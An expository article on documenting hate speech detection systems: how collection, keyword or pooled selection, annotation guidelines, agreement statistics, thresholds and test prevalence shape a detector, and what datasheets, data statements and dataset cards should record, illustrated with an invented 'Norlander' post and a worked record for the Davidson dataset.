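# Documenting hate speech detection systems: dataset records, model cards and the reporting of systematic reviews

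## What does a published hate speech detector consist of, and who needs it documented?

Hate speech detection is the automatic flagging of text that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group. Platforms and researchers use it when there is too much text for people to read. Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, handled about 500 million requests a day in 2021, as Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues report in *Lost in Moderation* (2025).

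The core of a hate speech detection system is a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled texts to give each new text a label or a score. Those labelled texts are also part of the system. Academic teams usually publish a file of labelled posts and a paper about it, and sometimes the trained model. People outside the team then use the file to train their own models, install the published model or compare the system with others.

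*A Systematic Review of Hate Speech Automatic Detection Using Natural Language Processing* (Jahan and Oussalah, 2021) divides building a detector into four parts: preparing a dataset, turning text into numerical features, training a model and evaluating it. Nearly all the human judgement in this scheme falls in the first part. We can see this by following an invented post through the process in smaller steps. The post reads "Another Norlander family on our street. Lock up your bikes." Norlanders are an imaginary national minority.

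### From post to label

If a post is deleted after a month, a team that collects posts as they appear will have it, but a team that searches the platform half a year later will not. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied tweets captured about ten minutes after posting on one day in September 2022. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Non-hateful tweets disappeared almost as often, so late collection doesn't necessarily remove a larger share of hateful posts, but it does change what the dataset contains. Released files rarely show how long after posting the data was collected.

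Next the team **selects** posts for labelling. Hateful posts are rare. In the same audit, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 29. Many teams therefore search for slurs and other "hate words", so the Norlander post, which has none, never reaches an annotator. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tried pooling instead. They trained several classifiers on older datasets, kept every tweet that any of them scored above a cut-off, and sampled from those at random. Hateful tweets made up 14.1% of the result, against 31% in the keyword dataset with the highest share among those they compared, but the pool also caught hate that contained no listed word. Such posts are hard for detectors. The best of three models found 55% of the hateful test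 tweets with a listed word and 27% of those without, though the second figure rests on only 15 tweets. Readers can't work out the word list, or what it missed, from the posts in a keyword dataset.

Then someone **writes guidelines**, which have to define hate speech. Definitions differ depending on their purpose. Legislatures fit theirs to local law and culture, and *HatePRISM* (2025) notes that free-speech law in the United States protects hate speech. The United Nations acknowledges that international law has no agreed definition, according to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025). Platforms need rules for moderation, while researchers tend to shape a definition around their own question. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) notes that some definitions depend on the speaker's intention, others on the content or the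 effect on the victim.

*xList-Hate* (2026) compared the definitions of international organisations and platforms and found that all of them combine a protected group with hostile content. The Norlander post is a borderline case. Its hint that Norlanders steal bicycles fits one research definition collected in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which covers ascribing negative attributes to people because of their group. The definition in the European Union's code of conduct with technology companies requires public incitement to violence or hatred, and the post arguably does not meet it.

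The choice of definition can change the totals considerably. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same day of Twitter as the 2026 audit and estimated that 0.7% of tweets were hateful on average. It counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in German, whereas the audit followed Twitter's policy, which did not protect such groups. The averages also cover different samples, so definition explains only part of the gap. Readers cannot tell from the labels alone which definition the annotators were given, and *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that 23 of 135 datasets reported no definition.

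Three annotators now **label** the post. Two call it hateful and the third takes it for a joke. It may have been a Norlander joking with a cousin, and the conversation above the post would show whether it was. The files seldom record whether the annotators saw that conversation or only the text of the post.

Teams report how well their annotators agreed, and raw percentages flatter them, because two people who both answer "not hateful" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

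κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. Suppose they label 100 posts. Both call 5 hateful, both call 85 not hateful, and they disagree on the other 10, with each calling a different 5 hateful. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each used "hateful" for 10 posts in 100, so chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had called half the posts hateful, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

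Real datasets show the same effect. Rahman and colleagues observed 72% raw agreement but a Fleiss' kappa, the version that handles more than two annotators, of only 0.16, which implies chance agreement of about 67%. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, gave 0.58 for the same annotations, so readers can learn little from an agreement figure unless the paper names the statistic.

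To train a classifier, the team usually merges the three labels into one. The Norlander post is labelled hateful under a majority vote but would not be if the rule required unanimity. Perspective instead uses the proportion of annotators who find a text toxic, a broader category than hateful that includes plain rudeness. If 3 of 10 annotators find a text toxic, its training label is 0.3 (Bhandari, *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, 2023). Of the 22 datasets in Bhandari's table, 12 used a majority vote and three used an average. The table gives no method for five, because the information was missing or the question did not apply. A file that contains only the merged label doesn't show which rule was used or whether any annotator disagreed.

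### From label to decision

**Training** adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Some of those numbers start out random, and a setting called the seed determines their starting values. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly, changing only the seed. The resulting models did about equally well on average, but for roughly 30% of texts the decision could change from one model to another. The Norlander post seems likely to be such a text, since its wording is mild but its implication is nasty. A published model comes from one such training run, and its files don't show how many others the team did or why it kept this one.

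The trained model gives the post a score, say 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone must set a **threshold**, the score above which the system calls a text hateful. With two classes the default is 0.5, and lowering it makes the model flag texts more readily, as *To Jev or Not?* (2026) explains. The system would pass the Norlander post at a threshold of 0.5 but flag it at 0.4.

Published papers sometimes omit the threshold. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tried to reproduce a comparison of detectors on machine-written text and found no thresholds in the original paper. After contacting its authors, they reconstructed the values from the lowest score among texts marked hateful and the highest score among the rest. Changing the threshold affected the results only slightly for four of the detectors. For two others, HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain, performance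 fell sharply outside a narrow range, so a wrong guess at the threshold would have made them look much worse.

A platform then has to act on the output by allowing the post, flagging it, removing it or sending it to a human reviewer. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that a model with good benchmark scores may still behave poorly once these actions depend on it.

### Testing and release

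To **test** a detector, the team runs it on labelled posts that it did not train on and sorts the outcomes into a confusion matrix:

| | Detector flags the post | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Label says hateful | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Label says not hateful | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these four counts.

- The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of hateful posts that the detector catches. Recall is another name for it.
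- The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of harmless posts that it flags by mistake.
- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful.
- F1 combines two of them: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are.

Precision, and F1 with it, depends heavily on prevalence, the share of hateful posts in the test set. Take a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Run it once on a test set that is half hateful and once on a random sample with the 0.29% prevalence of the Twitter audit:

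| | 1,000 posts, half hateful | 100,000 posts, 0.29% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 232 |
| False negatives | 100 | 58 |
| False positives | 25 | 4,986 |
| True negatives | 475 | 94,724 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 94% | 4% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The detector is identical in both columns. In the second, about 21 of every 22 flagged posts are innocent.

Measurements on real tweets support this. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues used average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Across the models and languages they tested, it was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random day of tweets. The arithmetic above explains some of that drop. Other causes include the models' tendency to classify merely offensive tweets as hateful. A downloaded model does not include its test posts, so the user cannot tell from the files how the team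 chose them.

The last component is the **release**. Rahman and colleagues discarded 274 of their 4,999 final-round tweets because the annotators' answers contradicted one another or still treated pornography as hate. Their paper reports this, but nobody could infer it from the remaining 4,725 rows. Because of platform rules, Tonneau and colleagues deposited tweet identifiers, labels and model scores for the 2026 audit without the text, which users must fetch from the platform themselves. If the Norlander post's author has deleted it, users will have its label but not its text.

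### Three kinds of document, four kinds of reader

The missing decisions belong in different documents. A dataset record covers the steps from collection to merged labels, along with anything dropped before release. Datasheets and data statements are two established formats for it. A model record, often called a model card, covers training, thresholds, test results and intended uses. A systematic review compares many systems, and its report must also describe how the reviewers found the systems, which criteria they applied and what they accepted as evidence.

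A researcher who wants to reuse a dataset needs the dataset record most. Bhandari argues that teams should disclose each choice so that others can judge whether the data suit another task. Someone studying insinuation of the Norlander sort would want to rule out any dataset built from a list of slurs, and could do so quickly if the record gave the selection method.

A platform or charity choosing a classifier needs to know what mistakes it will make, on whose posts, and at what threshold. Commercial providers leave much of this undocumented. Hartmann and colleagues audited five moderation services and found that four did not disclose the model type and three did not disclose the model date. Customers also had to set the threshold, and a poor choice can cause many errors. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate, Perspective's scores separated hateful from harmless text fairly well, but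 at the threshold used in the audit it missed 75% of the hate. Overall figures can also hide high error rates for one group. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people toxic, although only 200 were.

The intended use matters as much. In the 2026 audit, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall, which rules out automatic removal for most purposes. But about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so the same models could help prioritise tweets for human review. A charity with two volunteers and a platform with a thousand moderators both need these figures, though they would draw different conclusions from them.

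Charities and governments may rarely read this literature. *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (Wong, 2024) reports that the field's most cited paper had 2,861 citations in Google Scholar and two in Overton, a database of policy documents. Poor documentation might be one reason, though citation counts cannot show this.

The person whose post a platform removed is in the weakest position. If the Norlander post was a joke between cousins, the person who wrote it would want to know which definition the platform applied, how close the score came to the threshold, and whether a human reviewed it. Experimenting with the detector would not answer these questions. Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody can identify an arbitrary decision by probing a deployed model, because the arbitrariness comes from choices made during training. The poster therefore depends on what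 the developer recorded and the platform passes on.

Review authors need the same facts about every system, and they generally have only public information. Wong rated 48 systems, counting each training dataset as a system, using only publications and data repositories. Wong rated a principle "not met" when those sources held no evidence for it, so a team that briefed its annotators carefully but didn't report it could score the same as a team that didn't brief them.

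## What should the record of a hate speech dataset say?

Two teams proposed standard formats for dataset records in 2018: datasheets, for any kind of data, and data statements, for language data. A team documenting a hate speech dataset can use either format but has to add to it, because neither has a separate field for the definition of hate speech or for the groups under attack.

### Datasheets

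Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Their version for data is a list of questions in seven groups:

- Motivation: why the team made the dataset, who they are and who paid for it.
- Composition: what one item consists of, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, what the labels mean, and whether readers could identify anyone.
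- Collection process: how and when the team got the data, how it sampled, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in the data knew and consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the team changed or removed, and whether it kept the raw data.
- Uses: what others have done with the dataset, and what nobody should do with it.
- Distribution: who can get the dataset, in what form and under which licence.
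- Maintenance: who looks after it, how they announce corrections, and what happens to old versions.

Teams should read every question before collecting anything, so that problems come up while there is still time to change the plan.

The questions have to fit any dataset, so they cover labels only briefly. Labels are grouped with cleaning, and a team could describe them in a sentence or two. Hate speech datasets need more detail than that, because the labels are most of what the team adds to the posts.

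The list changed a good deal after the first draft of March 2018. That draft grouped legal and ethical questions in one section, and product teams tended to avoid them when they were presented that way. Gebru and colleagues moved these questions to the stages where they arise, so a question about consent now comes a few lines after one about sampling. After advice from lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked instead for the relevant facts, which a team can give without making a legal judgement. They also added a group of questions on uses.

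A datasheet remains a self-report. Gebru and colleagues warn that it does not verify what a dataset contains.

### Data statements and dataset cards

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman focused more on the people who wrote and labelled the text. They borrowed a practice from psychology and medicine, where researchers routinely describe the people they studied so that readers can judge who else the results apply to.

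Their format has nine fields. The curation rationale explains which texts the team chose and why. The language variety field gives a standard tag, such as en-US, and a description, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto, because "English" alone is not enough. Speaker demographics cover age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and the number of speakers. Annotator demographics cover much the same details, plus training, for the people who labelled the text or wrote the guidelines. The speech situation includes time, place and intended audience, and text characteristics are genre and topic. The last three fields are recording quality, other relevant information, and an appendix for datasets that reuse older ones.

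Bender and Friedman tried the format on about 19,000 tweets from two 2016 papers by Zeerak Waseem, the first written with Dirk Hovy. The completed statement contains facts that would be hard to guess from the labels. About 23% of the tweets are reactions to one Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*. Most of the 16 expert annotators were native Danish speakers, though the tweets are in English. Bender and Friedman also noted what they could not find out, including everything about the 1,065 crowdworkers except where they lived.

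Even so, the statement does not define hate speech. It also gives the number of accounts as more than 1,500, but Rahman and colleagues note that in the original collection one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well on such data by learning one person's habits. A record should therefore give the share of posts from the most prolific accounts as well as the number of accounts.

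In May 2020, 38 practitioners from 16 countries tried out the format at an online workshop, mostly on their own datasets. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe using the results, and then a comparison with datasheets, to expand the format into a second version with 15 fields. The new fields include preprocessing, limitations and ethical review. They renamed the "recording quality" field "capture quality" because participants had used it to report unreliable platform interfaces and linked posts that had since disappeared.

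McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out the third version, which has 17 fields, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. This version adds distribution and maintenance, which datasheets already covered. It also deals directly with filtered collections, for which the team should list the topics, keywords or other filters it used and give its reasons for each. If something is unknown, the team should say so.

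Dataset cards on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts datasets and models, draw on this earlier work. In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) started from data statements and model cards, and cited datasheets only as related work. Their template begins with practical matters such as the tasks a dataset supports and what its columns contain. It later covers the curation rationale, the sources of the text and the annotators, followed by social impact, biases and licence.

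The person who uploads a dataset may not have made it, and so may not know enough to complete its card. The card template also has "More Information Needed" as placeholder text in its sections, to encourage others to fill them in. A published card can therefore have every heading but very little information, which limits how much a reader can rely on it.

### What hate speech adds

The record should quote the definition of hate speech that the annotators saw, along with any examples or exceptions in their instructions. In a datasheet, this fits under the description of the labels. The third version of data statements has a place for a link to the annotation guidelines, but the record should still include the definition because links break.

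The record should state how many hateful posts the dataset contains about each target group, so that a user who wants to protect a particular minority can check the number for that group. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) found that their classifier was fairly good at recognising anti-black racism and homophobia but less reliable on kinds of hate that were rare in the data. For example, it missed an anti-Chinese tweet.

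The record should also include the dates when people wrote the posts and when the team collected them. Waseem and Hovy collected their tweets in late 2015, and the tweets date from April 2013 to December 2015. Users or Twitter had therefore had more than two years to delete the oldest tweets before collection, but a few weeks at most to delete the newest.

Privacy is harder to protect in hate speech datasets than in most text datasets because the people involved include the targets of abuse. McMillan-Major and Bender count both a text's author and anyone it refers to as data subjects, so an abusive tweet that names its victim has two, and probably neither agreed to appear in a dataset. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the team notified people, whether they consented and whether they can withdraw. For posts taken from a public platform, the answer to all three will often be no, and the record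 should include that. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend a procedure for removal requests. They also advise teams to report demographics only for the dataset as a whole, and to estimate them from surveys of similar populations instead of guessing people's gender from their names.

### How the search shapes the dataset

Keyword lists largely determine which kinds of hate a dataset contains. Waseem and Hovy gathered their first search terms from feminist Facebook groups and added others by intuition. The final list included "MKR", the initials of *My Kitchen Rules*, and phrases linking Islam with terrorism. The sexist tweets in their dataset are mostly about the show, and the racist ones are mostly about Islam.

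Davidson and colleagues searched the same platform with a lexicon from Hatebase, a website where users submit words they consider hateful. The lexicon included "bird" and "charlie", so the search returned many harmless tweets. A majority of annotators labelled only 5% of the sample as hate speech and 76% as merely offensive. Training a detector on one of the two datasets would expose it to little of what the other contains, even though both are collections of hateful tweets in English.

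Pooling, which Rahman and colleagues borrowed from information retrieval, uses trained models instead of a word list to select tweets. They used 25 models, one for each combination of five classifier types and five older datasets. They sampled at random from the tweets that scored above a cut-off because taking only the highest-scoring ones produced too little variety.

To measure the benefit of pooling, Rahman and colleagues counted the hateful tweets with and without a word from a standard list of hate words. For every 100 with a listed word, the pooled dataset had about 15 without. An older dataset that combined keyword search with random sampling had about 10. Rahman and colleagues give datasets built only by keyword search a score of zero, but this seems to follow from the definition more than from a count. Waseem and Hovy searched for "MKR", the initials of the television show My Kitchen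 Rules, and also collected the timelines of some prolific users, so their data probably include hateful tweets with no listed word.

The gain also depends on the definition of hate speech. Rahman and colleagues print two examples of hate without hate words, and both are jibes at Republicans or liberals, which many definitions would exclude.

Pooling can also miss hateful posts, because its models learned from older datasets, most of which came from keyword searches. Those unlike the posts in these datasets may score too low to enter the pool. Rahman and colleagues therefore also tested active learning, in which annotators label a few posts, a model trains on them and picks the next post to label, and the cycle repeats. This method found about 80% of the hateful tweets after annotators had labelled half the collection. However, they tested it only on tweets that pooling had already selected,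 where hate was far more common than on the platform.

Whichever method a team uses, the record should let a reader work out which posts could never have entered the dataset. For a keyword search, it should list all the keywords, the version of the list, the date of the search and any accounts the team followed. For pooling, it should identify the original stream of posts, the older datasets, the models and the cut-off.

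### Post identifiers or text

A team can publish the text of each post or only its identifier. Tonneau and colleagues published only identifiers for their 2026 audit. *Hate and Abusive Speech on Twitter*, the repository for a 2018 paper, also omits the text. Each of its roughly 100,000 rows pairs a tweet identifier with a majority label.

Releasing a dataset as tweet identifiers leaves control with the people who posted the tweets. When someone deletes a tweet, it is missing from every copy fetched afterwards. But the dataset then shrinks, and unevenly, so two teams that test detectors on it a year apart may be using different posts. Tonneau and colleagues found that about a fifth of hateful tweets were gone after five months, so the difference can be large.

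Releasing the text of posts keeps the dataset stable and lets others repeat an experiment exactly. It also keeps deleted posts in circulation, and anyone who searches for the exact words may find the author, even if the team has removed the username. One compromise is to release text only to researchers who sign an agreement. McMillan-Major and Bender suggest restricted access for data unsuited to open release. They also suggest that teams who maintain their dataset consider a licence that forbids others to host copies without keeping them up to date.

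The record should include the route the team took and the reason for it. If the team released identifiers, the record should also give the number of posts still available on a stated date. Version numbers help too, because a dataset can change after its paper is published. When Rahman and colleagues used the 2018 dataset, they found 100,000 tweets online instead of the 80,000 reported in the paper. They had to ask the dataset's creators, who had added 20,000 after publication. Removing duplicates left about 92,000.

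### A worked record

The table below is a short data statement for the dataset of Davidson and colleagues, with extra rows for hate speech. The licence comes from Ecosyste.ms, an index of public code repositories. Everything else comes from their paper and the README of the dataset's GitHub repository, *hate speech and offensive language*.

| Field | What the sources give | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
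| Purpose | To separate hate speech from language that is only offensive | Funding |
| Definition | Language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members | The further paragraph of explanation that annotators saw |
| Selection | A search for Hatebase terms led to 33,458 users. The team collected their timelines (85.4 million tweets) and took a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing a term | The version of the lexicon |
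| Platform and dates | Twitter | Dates of the tweets and of collection |
| Language variety | Nothing, though the quoted tweets are in English | The whole field |
| Speakers | Only the number of users whose timelines the team collected | Demographics, and the number of users in the final sample |
| Annotators | CrowdFlower workers, at least three per tweet | Their number, location, demographics, training and pay |
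| Labels | Hate speech, offensive or neither, by majority. The team dropped tweets without one, leaving 24,802 | The statistic behind the 92% agreement score |
| Target groups | Discussion of racist, homophobic and sexist tweets | Counts for each group |
| Consent and ethics | Nothing | The whole field |
| Privacy | The authors altered the tweets they quote, to protect identities | Treatment of usernames in the data |
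| Release | A CSV file and a Python pickle file, under an MIT licence | A version number |
| Maintenance | Ended, but the README gives a contact address | A procedure for removing tweets |

Bender and Friedman also propose a short form of 60 to 100 words for papers that reuse a dataset. For this one it could read:

> The dataset has 24,802 tweets, apparently in English, each containing a term from the Hatebase lexicon. The team sampled them at random from the timelines of 33,458 users. At least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the majority decided the final label. About 5% of the tweets are hate speech. The dates of the tweets, the varieties of English, the target groups, and the number and background of the annotators are unknown. The team no longer maintains the repository.

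The missing language variety is one of the more serious gaps. Davidson and colleagues note that some African Americans use a word in everyday conversation that can otherwise be a slur, and annotators unfamiliar with that usage could easily mislabel it. The README links to a later paper by the team on racial bias in this dataset. The omission was common at the time. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two conferences in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

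The precaution in the privacy row protected the handful of people quoted in the paper but was not extended to the thousands of tweets in the file. Hugging Face's *Hate Speech and Offensive Language* is a copy of the same data, and according to its card, the usernames are not anonymised. The copy has 24,783 rows, 19 fewer than the paper reports, and the card does not explain the difference.

### Is it too much work?

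Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet always takes time and can expose a company to legal risk. Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a data statement takes no more than two or three hours once the team has the information. This excludes the time needed to gather demographics or go through ethics review, and the estimate is based on only two statements, one of them for a project of Friedman's own.

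The burden could also fall unevenly. Bender and Friedman imagine a future in which a leading conference makes detailed statements compulsory. In this scenario, the number of papers from under-represented regions falls because the conference rejects them over incomplete statements, while other researchers reuse old datasets instead of making new ones because they can copy the existing statements. Bender and Friedman recommend mentoring for authors and several years of ordinary use before anyone sets a standard.

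Shorter formats, such as the 60-to-100-word summary, take less work. Gebru and colleagues accept that some teams will document less, as Google did with its data cards. Templates also help, and the University of Washington (2020) released one for data statements that anyone may copy and adapt without restriction. A team that publishes several datasets from the same platform, with the same guidelines, could reuse much of its first record. McMillan-Major and Bender suggest having an outsider interview the team field by field, which quickly shows where an answer is too vague.

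Someone still has to fill in the template, however. In an April 2024 copy of the Hugging Face card for Davidson and colleagues' data, the title was still "[Dataset Name]" and ten sections contained only the placeholder. Anyone with the paper could have filled in at least four of them within minutes, because it explains why the team made the dataset, how the tweets were collected, how annotators labelled them and who was responsible.

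Davidson and colleagues could have given the dates and the number of annotators in a sentence each in 2017. Now someone would have to find the old project files, since the columns on the Hugging Face card include no date or tweet identifier to show when people posted. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that collection and processing were the least complete sections in the public repositories it examined. A team with only an hour to spare should start with those sections and record the search terms, the dates and the instructions to annotators.

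## What should be reported about the people and rules behind the labels?

Dataset creators can ask annotators either to apply a policy, whatever they think of it, or to give their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. A platform that wants a detector to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know how people react to a post needs descriptive ones. The paper recommends choosing one approach and telling the dataset's users which, because labels collected without that choice neither follow a single rule nor show the range of opinion.

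### One definition or many opinions

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 tweets from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labelling the same tweets.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
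| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last row matters most for documentation. Annotators with a short definition agreed no more than those who gave their own opinion, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. The annotators with the definition probably still relied on their own judgement. Readers may therefore learn very little about how annotators made their decisions from a paper that quotes a one-sentence definition. The full guidelines can be long (a set that a Facebook whistleblower shared in 2021 was 300 pages long), but a team can put them in an appendix or a repository.

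Agreement also means something different under each approach. When annotators are supposed to apply one definition, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines did not cover the case, so a low kappa is a reason to revise them. When annotators give their own views, a low kappa may only mean that opinions differ, though careless work would lower it too. A high kappa isn't proof of quality, since people can apply a poor definition consistently.

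A team can investigate disagreements by going back to its annotators. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) did this for 47 English Reddit comments. All the annotators had originally given the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted different answers as agreement if they accepted them as equally right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. The sample was small, and it favoured agreement because it included only comments on which the annotators had agreed about the first few questions.

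Even detailed guidelines have gaps. For example, a rule against calling a group criminals might not make clear whether "Lock up your bikes" breaks it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text, because teams usually lose this information. A user of the dataset could then see why two people labelled the Norlander post hateful and decide whether to accept their reason.

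### What to report

The approach affects most of what the record should include:

| Item | If annotators apply one definition | If annotators give their own views |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full guidelines, with examples and later revisions | The exact question and anything else annotators read |
| Recruitment | Relevant expertise or experience | The population of interest and how the team sampled it |
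| Training | Practice rounds, tests and the pass mark | Anything that could have steered the answers |
| Annotators per text | The number, and which annotators labelled which texts | The same, with enough people per text to show a spread of opinion |
| Demographics and beliefs | Enough to reveal likely blind spots | Enough to compare the annotators with the population |
| Agreement | A check on the guidelines and their use | A measure of how much opinions differ |
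| Disagreements | Who settled them, and how | The individual labels, plus the rule behind any merged label |

Under either approach, the record should cover annotators' pay, the posts that were discarded and the support annotators were given. Pay is easiest to judge when the hourly rate is reported together with the time the work took. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) paid annotators $12 an hour. Half of them finished rating 50 comments within 13 minutes, and 13 minutes at that rate comes to about $2.60.

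Reading abuse for hours can be distressing. Pei and Jurgens warned people about offensive content and asked for their consent before showing any comments. The students who worked on ToxiREX could stop at any point. Only nine of the papers in *Web(er) of Hate* discuss the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers. Those nine mention mental health support, briefings and regular check-ins. The record should list the measures the team took and say whether people who stopped early were still paid for the work they had done, since otherwise stopping would have cost them money. It should also give the number who left, because those most upset by the posts may leave first, and the remaining labels would then come from people who are less upset by abuse.

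### Do identity and beliefs change the labels?

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies run in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answered questions about their beliefs and identity. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing.

Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and this was the strongest link with ratings of these posts. Conservatives also gave lower ratings (−0.44). The annotators' race mattered less. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, against 3.59 from white annotators, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. They also did not differ significantly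 in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, which Sap and colleagues had not expected.

The second study was closer to ordinary dataset work, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Annotators' race and politics were no longer significantly linked to ratings of those posts, though conservatives rated posts in African American English as more racist. Annotators in both studies gave their personal opinions, so detailed guidelines might reduce these differences. Guidelines would probably not remove them, since Sap and colleagues cite evidence of racial bias in datasets whose annotators had definitions.

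Pei and Jurgens found effects of race and age in a broader sample. They recruited 262 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race, and asked them to rate 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. This produced 13,036 ratings. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings about 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

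Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed these ratings and came to a more cautious conclusion. The original analysis allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others. Each person rated about 50 comments, so the analysis could count one strict person's ratings as 50 separate pieces of evidence about a whole group. When Maurer and colleagues gave each annotator a separate baseline, no demographic effect remained significant, although the estimates hardly changed. For example, the gap between Black and Asian annotators went from 0.18 to 0.19 points, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The differences could still be real, but 262 people seem to be too few to establish them.

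The second study by Sap and colleagues did allow for differences between individual annotators, which makes its results on beliefs more convincing. Maurer and colleagues also found effects that depend on the combination of annotator and text. For example, in Pei and Jurgens' data, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. The patterns varied considerably across the four datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed, so a team can't assume that a finding from one of them will hold in its own data.

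Experiments in predicting individual ratings face a similar difficulty. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on five datasets, including Pei and Jurgens' ratings. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people whose ratings it had already seen, but barely helped with new people. Most of the gain came from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which suggests that the model was using these details to identify individuals.

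Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, report a more favourable result. On a hate speech dataset, the best model without demographics predicted individual labels with an F1 of 0.61, and their model with a fuller set of attributes reached 0.73. But they divided the data by text, so many annotators appeared in both the training and test data, and their model may also have been recognising individual annotators.

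These studies support asking annotators about relevant beliefs more than they support collecting a long list of demographics. Sap and colleagues used one question per belief in their second study, so this doesn't have to take long. Some demographics still matter for particular kinds of hate. For example, anyone using a dataset of anti-Norlander posts would want to know whether any annotators were Norlanders.

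The record should also state who labelled which posts. In one dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators seemed to give lower ratings to posts with slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters. They traced this to which posts those annotators happened to receive. None of the four datasets identified the batches in which annotators received the posts.

### Five labels, three datasets

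Suppose five annotators label the Norlander post, and three call it hateful. The same five annotators also label 999 other posts. Of the 1,000 posts, 20 get five votes for "hateful", 30 get four, 50 get three, 80 get two, 120 get one and 700 get none. The team could merge the votes in several ways:

| Rule | The Norlander post | Posts in the dataset | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Hateful | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
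| Hateful only with at least four votes | Not hateful | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Discard any post without a unanimous label | Missing | 720 | 20 (2.8%) |

The annotators gave the same answers in all three cases. Discarding changes the dataset most, because it removes every post that people found difficult. A detector tested on the remaining 720 posts would probably look better than it would on a real platform. Annotator agreement would also be perfect if the team calculated it after discarding those posts, so the record should give the figure for all the posts.

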